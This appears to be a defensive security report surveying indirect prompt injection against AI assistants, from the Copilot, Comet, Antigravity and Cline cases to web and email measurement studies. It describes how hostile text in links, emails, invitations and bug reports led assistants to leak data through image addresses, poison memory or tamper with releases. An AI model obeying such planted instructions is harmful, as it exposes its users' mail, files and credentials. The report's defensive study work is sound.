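In 2026 the security company Varonis reported three flaws in Copilot that attackers could exploit with a link instead of an email. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained a request that Copilot carried out as though the user had typed it. This blurs the line between direct and indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never has access to the victim's Copilot but the hostile text arrives as the user's own request. Training a model to distrust documents and emails would not help, because the model is supposed to obey its user.

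The first was Varonis' *Reprompt*, which affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. After a user clicked a single link, an attacker could ask Copilot for the user's name, location, holiday plans and past conversations, and for a summary of the files the user had opened that day. The attacker's server could send further questions based on Copilot's answers, even after the user had closed the chat. Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, was not vulnerable.

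Reprompt needed no connectors or plugins. Links can fill in the user's request, so a reviewer has to count them among the ways text can reach the assistant, which an ordinary buyer is unlikely to think of. A reviewer who assumed that only the user could enter text might have rated this assistant's exposure as low.

Five months after Microsoft patched Reprompt, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that the same entry method worked on Copilot Enterprise Search, which surprised Varonis' researchers. Copilot Enterprise Search finds a company's emails, meetings and files, a narrower job than the general chat assistant's. But it had all of its user's access, so after one click an attacker could have it search the user's mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. The demonstration extracted an email's subject line, where services often put login codes.

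As in EchoLeak, the attack sent data out in the address of an image. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's record of SearchLeak, dates from 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis published. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", stated that nobody had exploited it and told customers it had already fixed it. The numerical score was only 6.5, partly because the attack required a click. Microsoft's verbal ratings and the numerical scores are separate scales, so the same flaw can sound severe or moderate depending on which one a news report uses.

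The third flaw, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), was also in Copilot Personal, this time with connectors to Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. Copilot could leak the data when it fetched a web address, as it routinely does to summarise pages. The flaw let someone else use Copilot's permission to read the mail. Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor the connector was at fault, because the user had granted that permission.

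CoSnitch also included an ordinary indirect prompt injection. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's long-term memory, which the assistant consults in later conversations, while the user received a normal-looking summary. The instruction would survive a password change and remain until the user deleted it. In one test, it made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. Blocking new entries of this kind would not remove existing ones.

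Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 and recorded no exploitation, and Varonis saw no sign of any. The advisory credits three people, one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no stated employer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that more than one of them found the flaw independently. If so, an attacker could also have found it in the eight months before the patch.

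### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. As before, the attacker sent an email that the victim never had to open, and Copilot retrieved it when the victim made an ordinary request.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes attacks that sent data out through an image address, a saved file link and code run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain such code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knew of no use of them in real attacks.

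Microsoft also recorded other flaws in its Copilot products between EchoLeak and ReLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak and no known exploitation. These records contain little detail about what went wrong, so the table covers only cases with fuller public accounts.

| Case and tool | Everyday purpose | Who could write to it | What it could read | How data could leave | Vendor's response | Evidence of real use |
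|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answering questions about work | Anyone who could email the user | Mail, files, internal sites, Teams chats, chat history | Image address | Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025 | None known to Microsoft or Aim |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Researching and writing reports | Anyone who could email the user | Connected Gmail inbox | Web address the agent visited | Not given | Not given beyond controlled tests |
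| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | General questions and chat | Anyone whose link the user clicked | Personal details, past chats, recent files | Web address Copilot fetched | Microsoft patched it in January 2026 | Varonis reports none |
| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | Finding work email and files | Anyone whose link the user clicked | Mail, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive | Image address | Microsoft announced a fix on 4 June 2026 | None known to Microsoft |
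| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal with connectors | General questions, including about the user's mail and files | Anyone whose link the user clicked, or whose page the user had Copilot summarise | Gmail, Google Drive, calendar, OneDrive, past chats, memory | Web address Copilot fetched | Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 | None known to Microsoft or Varonis |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answering questions about work | Anyone who could email the user | Work email, chats and files | Image address, saved file link or code | Microsoft patched the three attacks between September and November 2026 | None known to Cato |

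### Whether the fixes changed the design

The tools in the table do routine jobs, and none needed unusual permissions to leak data. They had their users' access, and a stranger could reach them with an email or a link. In most cases, a browser or the assistant sent the data out as part of a web address it loaded for an ordinary reason, such as showing a picture or reading a page.

Microsoft maintains that layers of protection, and quick repairs when researchers get through them, keep the risk under control. In a statement to Goldman about EchoLeak, it thanked Aim for reporting the flaw before it could harm customers and promised further "defense-in-depth measures", meaning extra layers in case one fails. Microsoft responded to Reprompt in much the same way, according to CyberMaterial.

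Several facts support this view. Aim spent about three months examining Copilot and had to combine several weaknesses because no single one was enough. A fix on Microsoft's servers also protects every customer at once, whereas each website's developers had to fix SQL injection themselves. Nobody has publicly identified a victim of any attack in the table.

The repairs were quick to apply once they were ready, but Microsoft took roughly four months to fix EchoLeak, about five for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch, and the products stayed in use throughout. Gruss told Goldman that the time for EchoLeak was on the "(very) high side", partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft had to find and brief the right teams. That explanation is weaker for CoSnitch, which Varonis reported nearly a year after EchoLeak. Finding a flaw may not always take months of expert work, since Varonis' researchers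 learned much of what they needed for CoSnitch by asking Copilot how it worked.

The lack of known victims is evidence, but customers can't easily check it. These attacks leave few traces on a company's own machines, so customers depend on the vendor to search its server records. Microsoft stated in its entries for SearchLeak and CoSnitch that nobody had exploited the flaws, but both entries are first versions, written the day it announced the fix. Criminals may also have had little reason to use these attacks, since ordinary phishing still works.

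Microsoft said in its public notices on SearchLeak and CoSnitch that it had fully mitigated the problem, but it did not explain what it changed. Outsiders have to judge the fixes by what researchers find next, and the later flaws suggest that many of the fixes addressed individual flaws rather than the design. The link attack that Microsoft patched in the consumer product in January 2026 still worked in Enterprise Search some months later. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all sent data out of Copilot through an image address. Microsoft closed the three ReLeak attacks on three different dates, as one might expect if each needed its own repair. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells a competing remedy, but the dates of Microsoft's fixes support its complaint.

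Gruss told Goldman that the remedy is either a series of ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. Most of the measures Microsoft has made public look like ad hoc controls.

According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for company data, from displaying links at all after researchers found that it could leak information through them. This removed the whole channel instead of one way of abusing it, and users lost a small convenience. Reddy and Gujral say that after EchoLeak Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Such an option is closer to a design change, because it keeps outsiders' text away from the company's documents. But it also stops Copilot from answering questions about a customer's email, and answering such questions is one of the main reasons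 to connect it to a mailbox.

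## Reported exploits in browsers, coding tools and business software

An assistant with no access to email can still read text from strangers. Since the start of 2025, researchers have used web pages, calendar invitations, customer forms and public bug reports to misdirect widely used products. Most of these cases are demonstrations, like the ones against Copilot. But in February 2026, an unknown attacker reportedly used a bug report to tamper with a program that developers then downloaded about 4,000 times.

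### AI browsers

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant. One of its simplest jobs is to summarise the page on the screen, but it can also open other pages in the same browser, where the user may be logged in to a mailbox, a bank or an employer's systems.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on the Comet browser through a public Reddit comment. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, a user pressed the button to summarise a Reddit page, and Comet's assistant followed instructions in the comment. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

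The long-standing browser rules that stop one website from reading another's data didn't help here, because the assistant opened each site as the user. The attacker didn't need to run a website, because anyone with an account can comment on Reddit. A list of reputable sites would therefore protect Comet's users only if strangers couldn't write on those sites.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work, but after publishing its account on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped attacks of this kind. In October, according to PPC Land, Brave published a related flaw in which Comet took instructions written in images, in text too faint for people to notice.

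Perplexity had looked for such problems before Comet's launch, with help from the security firm Trail of Bits. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a test in which web pages led the assistant to collect a user's email from Gmail and send it to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity had closed the routes that the testers found, but the assistant could still open its user's mailbox, and Brave's attack later reached Gmail by a different route.

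Zenity Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security for AI agents, announced in March that a calendar invitation could also misdirect Comet. When a user asked the assistant to accept a meeting, text in the invitation made it read files on the user's computer and send their contents to the attacker. The user still got a normal reply about the meeting. A second attack used the assistant's access to 1Password, a password manager, to steal individual passwords or take over the whole account.

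Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* adds that Comet produced internal safety warnings during the file theft, but by then the data had left the computer. A buyer who hears that a tool detects prompt injection should therefore ask whether it can stop the action in time.

Perplexity fixed the browser flaw before Zenity published, and 1Password attributed the flaw to Comet rather than to its own product. However, The Decoder reports that some of the two companies' protections were optional, so the default configuration remained exposed.

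Other AI browsers have similar weaknesses. The security firm LayerX got all six tools it tested to leak data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June 2026 (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

### A code editor and two business systems

Antigravity is Google's code editor, with an AI agent that writes and tests software. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a demonstration in which a programmer asked the agent to add a feature by following a guide from the web. Text in the guide made the agent collect cloud credentials and private code from the project, then send them to the testers by opening a web address that contained them. This attack needed the agent's browser feature, but the testers found three other ways to leak data without it.

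PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, mentions no fix. It did not report the flaw privately because Google already warned new users that the editor could leak data. That warning may be fair to programmers who understand it and can keep credentials out of a project. But Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and one of the editor's main features is running several agents in the background, so few users are likely to check every action.

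Some business systems are exposed because they must accept text from outsiders. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 cases of prompt injection, including an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, the AI agent in Salesforce's customer-management software. The attacker submitted hostile text through a web form where potential customers leave their details, and the agent leaked customer records.

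The exposure is harder to notice in Grafana because it looks like an internal dashboard. Companies use it to monitor their servers, finances and customer records, and its logs can include text that an outsider sent to one of the company's systems. In April 2026 the security company Noma announced a flaw it called GrafanaGhost. According to Noma, as reported in CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, Grafana's AI assistant followed an outsider's instructions and sent company data out in the address of an image, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

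Noma and Grafana disagree about how dangerous GrafanaGhost was. Noma said the attack needed no action from a user. Joe McManus, the chief information security officer at Grafana Labs, replied that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant warned that they were malicious. Grafana said it had no evidence of real attacks. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* also quotes Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, who suggested that the findings might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies.

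If McManus is right, the attack would rarely have worked, because most people would stop at the warning. Noma sells AI security and Grafana has a product to defend, so neither is neutral. Still, Grafana patched the component that displays images, and by its own account the assistant reads hostile instructions in the logs. GrafanaGhost is good evidence that an assistant can read strangers' text through an internal dashboard, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can steal data without the user noticing.

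### Attacks that changed devices and code

Some attacks have taken actions as well as copied information. Brodt and colleagues describe an August 2025 demonstration in which a calendar invitation misdirected Google Assistant. Because the assistant could operate smart-home devices and open other apps, the attack controlled devices in the home and streamed video of the user through Zoom without consent. Zenity's attack on Comet also used a calendar invitation, but it led to stolen files and passwords because Comet had access to them.

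Attackers can also use bug reports. On GitHub, where many programmers share code, anyone with an account can usually file a report, called an issue, about a public project. In August 2025 Trail of Bits used an issue to make GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, add a backdoor to a project. A backdoor is a hidden way for an attacker to get into the software later. Brodt and colleagues report that such a change could pass human code review, the usual safeguard against bad code.

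Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, suffered a real attack. The company used a bot built on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues that people filed on GitHub. That job sounds low-risk, but the bot shared an automation service with the process that published Cline's releases. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could use text in an issue to obtain, through the bot, the credentials for publishing new versions.

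Eight days later, someone used the same flaw to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the bot. Khan had tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's project.

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on people's computers without their consent. Grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, because one machine can download a package more than once. Based on times in the AI Incident Database, the security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release 14 minutes after it appeared, but developers could still install it for almost eight more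 hours.

Cline said that the release delivered no malicious code and that its extensions for code editors were unaffected. Its users were fortunate, because someone who can publish a release can put almost anything in it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cline issued a corrected version, revoked the credential and updated its publishing method.

A list of the bot's own permissions might well not have revealed this danger, because the attacker reached the publishing credentials through the systems around the bot.

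| Case and tool | Everyday purpose | Who could write to it | What it could reach | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, Comet | Summarising web pages | Anyone who could comment on the page | Sites where the user was logged in | Leaked a login code | Perplexity's fixes were still incomplete after 20 August 2025 |
| Calendar invitation, Comet | Accepting meetings | Anyone who could send an invitation | Local files, 1Password | Leaked files and passwords | Perplexity fixed the browser flaw before publication, but some protections were optional |
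| Web guide, Antigravity | Writing code | The guide's author | Project code, credentials, a browser | Leaked code and credentials | Google warned users of the risk |
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | Managing customer relations | Anyone who filled in the web form | Customer records | Leaked customer records | Not given |
| GrafanaGhost, Grafana's assistant | Helping staff with monitoring data | Anyone whose text reached the logs | Data in Grafana | Leaked company data, though Grafana disputes how easily | Grafana patched the image component |
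| Calendar invitation, Google Assistant | Everyday requests | Anyone who could send an invitation | Home devices, other apps | Changed devices and streamed video | Not given |
| Bug report, Cline's sorting bot | Sorting bug reports | Anyone with a GitHub account | Publishing credentials, indirectly | Changed a published program | Cline replaced the release and revoked the credential |

### When an approved tool gains new powers

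After an organisation rates a tool, the tool may gain a connector, long-term memory or a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) without any change to its stated purpose.

ChatGPT is the best-documented example. People have always used it to answer questions and help with tasks, but Brodt and colleagues' cases show how the damage from outside text grew as OpenAI added features. In October 2023, text inside an image could make GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read pictures, give a bad answer.

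In September 2024, a researcher showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it leak data from later conversations as well. The next month, a planted instruction made ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from a page the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change what ChatGPT did without planting anything else.

ShadowLeak exploited a Gmail connector that let outsiders reach ChatGPT's research agent by email and gave the agent access to the user's inbox. In January 2026, a demonstration called ZombieAgent used a hostile email or file to put instructions into ChatGPT's memory. These instructions leaked data and spread copies of themselves.

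A company that approved ChatGPT in 2023 to answer staff questions could have accurately listed the same purpose on its approval form in 2026, even though the worst documented result had gone from a bad answer to a leak that could spread. Memory also makes an attack harder to undo. Disconnecting Gmail blocks one route of attack, but instructions already in memory, like those Varonis planted in Copilot, remain there.

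Skills raise a different problem because the model is supposed to follow them. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with its user's files. Days after its launch in January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated that a hostile skill file could make it send those files to an outsider. Brodt and colleagues include the case in their review. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents would break the skills feature, so someone has to judge whether a skill's author is trustworthy before adding the skill, much as they would with a program.

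Vendors add these powers because users want them. Chaikin and Sahib describe Brave's own plan for its assistant, Leo, to go from summarising a page about flights to booking a flight. They argue that a browser should keep such abilities separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody turns them on by accident, and should ask the user before each sensitive action. An assistant summarising a Reddit page could then not open the user's mailbox. This design limits the tool even if a vendor adds a feature in an update and nobody repeats the risk assessment.

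### From single leaks to longer operations

Based on their 36 cases, which run from February 2023 to January 2026, Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown from isolated tricks into malware-like operations, which they call "promptware". They divide an attack into up to seven stages: getting hostile text to the model, overcoming its restrictions, exploring what it can access, staying in place, receiving new instructions, spreading to other systems or users, and doing the intended harm.

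None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 had at least four, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. That makes 22 attacks with at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives 21 and its introduction gives "at least fifteen". No attack had more than five stages.

Counting stages can make an attack sound more elaborate than it was. A 2023 leak from Bing Chat already counts as three stages: entering, overriding the model's instructions and stealing the data. EchoLeak counts as four because the hostile email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and the review treats staying in place as a stage. Of the twelve attacks since the start of 2025 that include this stage, six qualify because hostile text waited in a mailbox, calendar, document or similar store.

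Attacks that spread to other systems, apps or users are better evidence of growth. The review includes none from 2023, three from 2024 and eight from the final period. Only two attacks in the set kept receiving new instructions through the model.

Nearly all of the cases are researchers' demonstrations. In the only theft the review describes, in November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public contest and the winner messaged the agent directly, so the case is weak evidence about the risk from hostile text in web pages or documents.

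The review covers cases chosen as "prominent", and Ben Nassi co-wrote both the review and three of the studies in the set. The attacks in all three reached five stages, among them the Google Assistant demonstration and a self-copying email attack from March 2024. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers can do more as products gain access and memory, but it can't show that criminals are doing the same.

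The attack on Cline is the best real example of what the review describes, though it happened the month after the review's cases end. The attacker reportedly used a bug report to reach the bot, then the publishing credentials, and then developers' computers. The incident shows that these longer attacks are possible outside a test, but one incident doesn't establish a trend.

Brodt and colleagues advise designers to assume that hostile text will get in and to limit what it can do. If Cline had kept its bot separate from its release process, the bot might still have followed the instructions in the bug report, but the attacker could not have used it to reach the publishing credentials.

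## What has been found on the public web and in real email

Researchers produced almost all of the exploits in email assistants, browsers and coding tools while looking for the worst thing an outsider could do. Other teams have searched web pages and email for instructions that people have planted for AI systems, and have found thousands, most of them crude.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

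*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. The researchers took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The phrases came from earlier research and published attacks, plus variants the researchers made by swapping in similar words.

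Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection also produce matches because they contain the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. In Common Crawl, they kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches. These were spread across 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

The researchers then added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. The added instances give a fuller picture of what people plant, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers searched specifically for pages with the suspicious phrases.

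Far fewer than 15,387 people wrote these instructions, since 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. Instances of the same template differ by only a few words. One template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data, so those hosts may well share a hosting company or software.

In Common Crawl, website operators had planted about 81% of the instances themselves. Another 18% were in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job postings. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger can put an instruction on an otherwise trustworthy page, as Brave did with a Reddit comment in its attack on Comet.

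### What the planted text was for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by aim. One instance can have several aims, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request to the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, nonsense or endless repetition |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Leave personal details or copyrighted text alone |
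| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular word, which reveals that an AI wrote the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task for an unrelated one |
| Promotion and reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend a product, cite the page or give only positive reviews |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or other secrets |

The paper classes disruption as offensive, but much of it targets programs that copy websites in bulk, so many of the people who planted it probably see it as self-defence. A smaller group of 157 instances contained commands to delete databases or files, or to do similar damage.

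Only 13 instances were attempts to obtain data. Nine targeted the system's developer instructions, which are usually much less valuable than a customer's records, and four targeted secrets.

Some of the text targeted tools that do routine office work, including 48 instances meant to make a hiring tool favour a job candidate. Employers also planted text in application forms to catch applicants who were using AI agents. Customer-support tools were the main targets of attempts to steal data or run commands. These tools often have access to user data and internal systems, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, so one successful attack could do more harm than thousands of spoiled summaries.

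About 87% of the instances of planted text were invisible to human readers, mostly because they were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained planted text then.

### Whether models obeyed it

To test whether the planted text worked, Khodayari and colleagues randomly chose 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand.

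Across all the models tested, models followed the planted text in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

The researchers' explanation is that code and structure show the model that a passage is hidden from human readers, while in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. If so, a developer who strips out formatting to keep the input short may make a summariser easier to misdirect.

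The lowest rates are less reassuring than they look. Models produced errors in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw-response trials, largely because the input was too long for some of them. Failing to produce a summary for this reason doesn't show that a model resisted the planted instruction. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because many of the instructions on these sites are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Converting a page to plain text leaves the headers out, so some of the plain-text trials may have contained no planted instruction.

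The commercial models flagged the planted text in about a quarter of their trials, more often than any other group. But in six cases across the whole experiment, a model warned about the instruction and still followed it.

These trials measured whether planted text changed a model's summary. None of the models could search a mailbox or make a payment, so the results can't show how often a connected assistant would leak data. The trials also used instructions that people had already planted, most of them crude. The unprotected models in Zverev and colleagues' benchmarks followed planted instructions far more often than the models in these trials did.

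Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search would miss unusual wording, most other languages and instructions inside images. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and an ordinary page to other visitors, including Common Crawl. For office tools, the largest omission is email, which Common Crawl does not archive. The attacks on Copilot known as EchoLeak and ReLeak arrived by email.

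### What security companies found on the web

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026, covering several monthly editions of Common Crawl with two to three billion pages each. Its staff searched for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away.

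Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. It reported that malicious instances rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't give the underlying counts, so it is hard to know how much the rise matters.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), which states that criminals are now "actively" using the technique. In its main example, a scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Other pages tried to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through a payment service.

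The scam page is good evidence that a fraudster thought the method worth some effort, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the text was meant to do, so a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no system ever obeyed it. Google found similar commands and thought them unlikely to succeed.

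Two more security companies have reported live pages designed for financial gain. Forcepoint found ten examples, some aimed at fraud or at stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against such attacks. That doesn't make the pages less real, but it gives the companies a reason to describe an attempt as an attack.

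### A phishing email with two readers

A phishing email that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026 is a reason to doubt that an AI tool is low-risk just because it can only summarise. Mayur Sewani, a Forcepoint researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that the damage from planted text grows with the AI's privileges, and that a browser AI "that can only summarize is low-risk". Most use-based ratings would put such a tool in the same category.

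Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained hidden text that could make the reader's AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

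The assistant in this attack doesn't need to send, open or pay for anything, because the employee does. Someone who has learned to distrust unexpected attachments may still trust a summary from the company's own software, and that summary appears to confirm the scam independently. Gibney, also at Forcepoint, had produced the same kind of harm in the laboratory.

Sewani is still right that an agent that can make payments could do more damage, and that a person using a summariser has a chance to stop the fraud. But that chance depends on whether the person checks the original message, which a summariser saves them from doing.

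Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victims and no assistant known to have obeyed the hidden text. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told a summarising tool to falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority task. Barracuda's recommendations to companies included stripping hidden text before an AI system reads a message and requiring human approval for payments and changes to supplier details.

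Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July 2025. Two months later, according to SC Media, the security company StrongestLayer found a phishing email with hidden text that described the message as a standard, low-risk invoice notice. The text targeted AI security scanners rather than the reader's assistant, so if it had worked, the scanner would have classified the scam as safe.

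### What email companies see

Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, another email security company, wrote in spring 2026 that the most common prompt injection they saw also tries to make an AI filter accept a malicious message. One fake cloud-storage notice contained text from a real Adidas newsletter, made invisible to the reader. A fake healthcare message contained a passage from a romance novel.

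These two examples resemble the old spammer's trick of padding a message with innocent words. They contain no instructions, so they are not indirect prompt injection as this report defines it, and Sublime's figures therefore cover more than planted commands. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool AI security tools made up almost all of the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had found "a few dozen" unique cases of the padding trick in one week, but said, "We did not see it work."

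California lists spam filters as a Low-risk use. In Sublime's data, they belong to the group of AI tools that attackers most often try to mislead.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), published by Sublime Security on 26 October 2026, describes a campaign Sublime found in which the emails did contain commands for an AI assistant. The emails went mainly to financial controllers. They posed as messages from the company's own founder or chief executive, carried invoices for about $88,000, and offered a discount that was about to expire. They also contained hidden instructions for any email agent to forward the message and its invoice to an accounts-payable address.

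An agent that obeyed would have moved a false invoice one step closer to payment by forwarding a message, which office assistants do every day. It would not have leaked anything secret or paid anyone. Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent reports no losses.

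A count of emails with hidden instructions can easily be wrong. Microsoft (2026) searched for a set of invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions from people. The search initially matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches were harmless, and many came from security products or researchers testing the technique.

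On 9 February 2026, the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for AI assistants. They came from a phishing campaign that used the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. Anyone who counted the characters without reading the emails would have mistaken millions of phishing emails for prompt injection attacks.

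### Tools for sale

At the end of July 2026, Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the email security company Proofpoint had seen people on closed criminal forums developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, some offered by subscription. Underhill (2026) covered the same trend in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

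Advertisements for these tools show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them, since criminals also cheat their customers. Steve Wilson, a security specialist interviewed by ReversingLabs, knew of the trade in these tools but had seen no evidence that indirect prompt injection had become "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet".

### Why serious flaws coexist with crude attacks

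Since EchoLeak, researchers have repeatedly shown that a single email or link could extract private data from a major product. But the web searches found mostly jokes and messages telling AI tools to keep out, and the email companies found mostly attempts to fool filters.

Part of this gap comes from how people collect the evidence. A disclosure presents the best attack a skilled team could find, sometimes after months of work, while a web search counts every match, however silly. The average planted instruction would therefore look crude even if a few capable criminals were at work. But this doesn't explain why the searches found so few serious attempts at theft, for which there are three likely reasons.

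Attackers may not have been very interested in prompt injection so far. Google suggests that criminals weigh effort against reward, and that the technique used to be difficult and unreliable. Bertiger and Wescott expect few attacks on agents that manage mailboxes until such agents are common. Meanwhile, criminals can still defraud people on a large scale without needing an AI assistant to obey them. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 Microsoft found a campaign of more than a million emails in which senders posing as executives told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000.

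The invoice emails that Sublime found in October follow almost the same pattern, with a hidden instruction added. A fraudster who is already sending the email can add that instruction with almost no extra effort, so attacks of this kind could spread well before they work reliably.

Some attacks may also have gone undetected. The web searches relied on known phrases and could not look inside inboxes. Email companies can search inboxes, so their low counts are more informative, but they can still miss attacks they don't recognise. Even when they find hidden text, its purpose can be unclear. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, describes a phishing campaign whose hidden text was only "potentially" meant for AI systems. An employee who acts on a false summary may also never learn that the summary caused the mistake.

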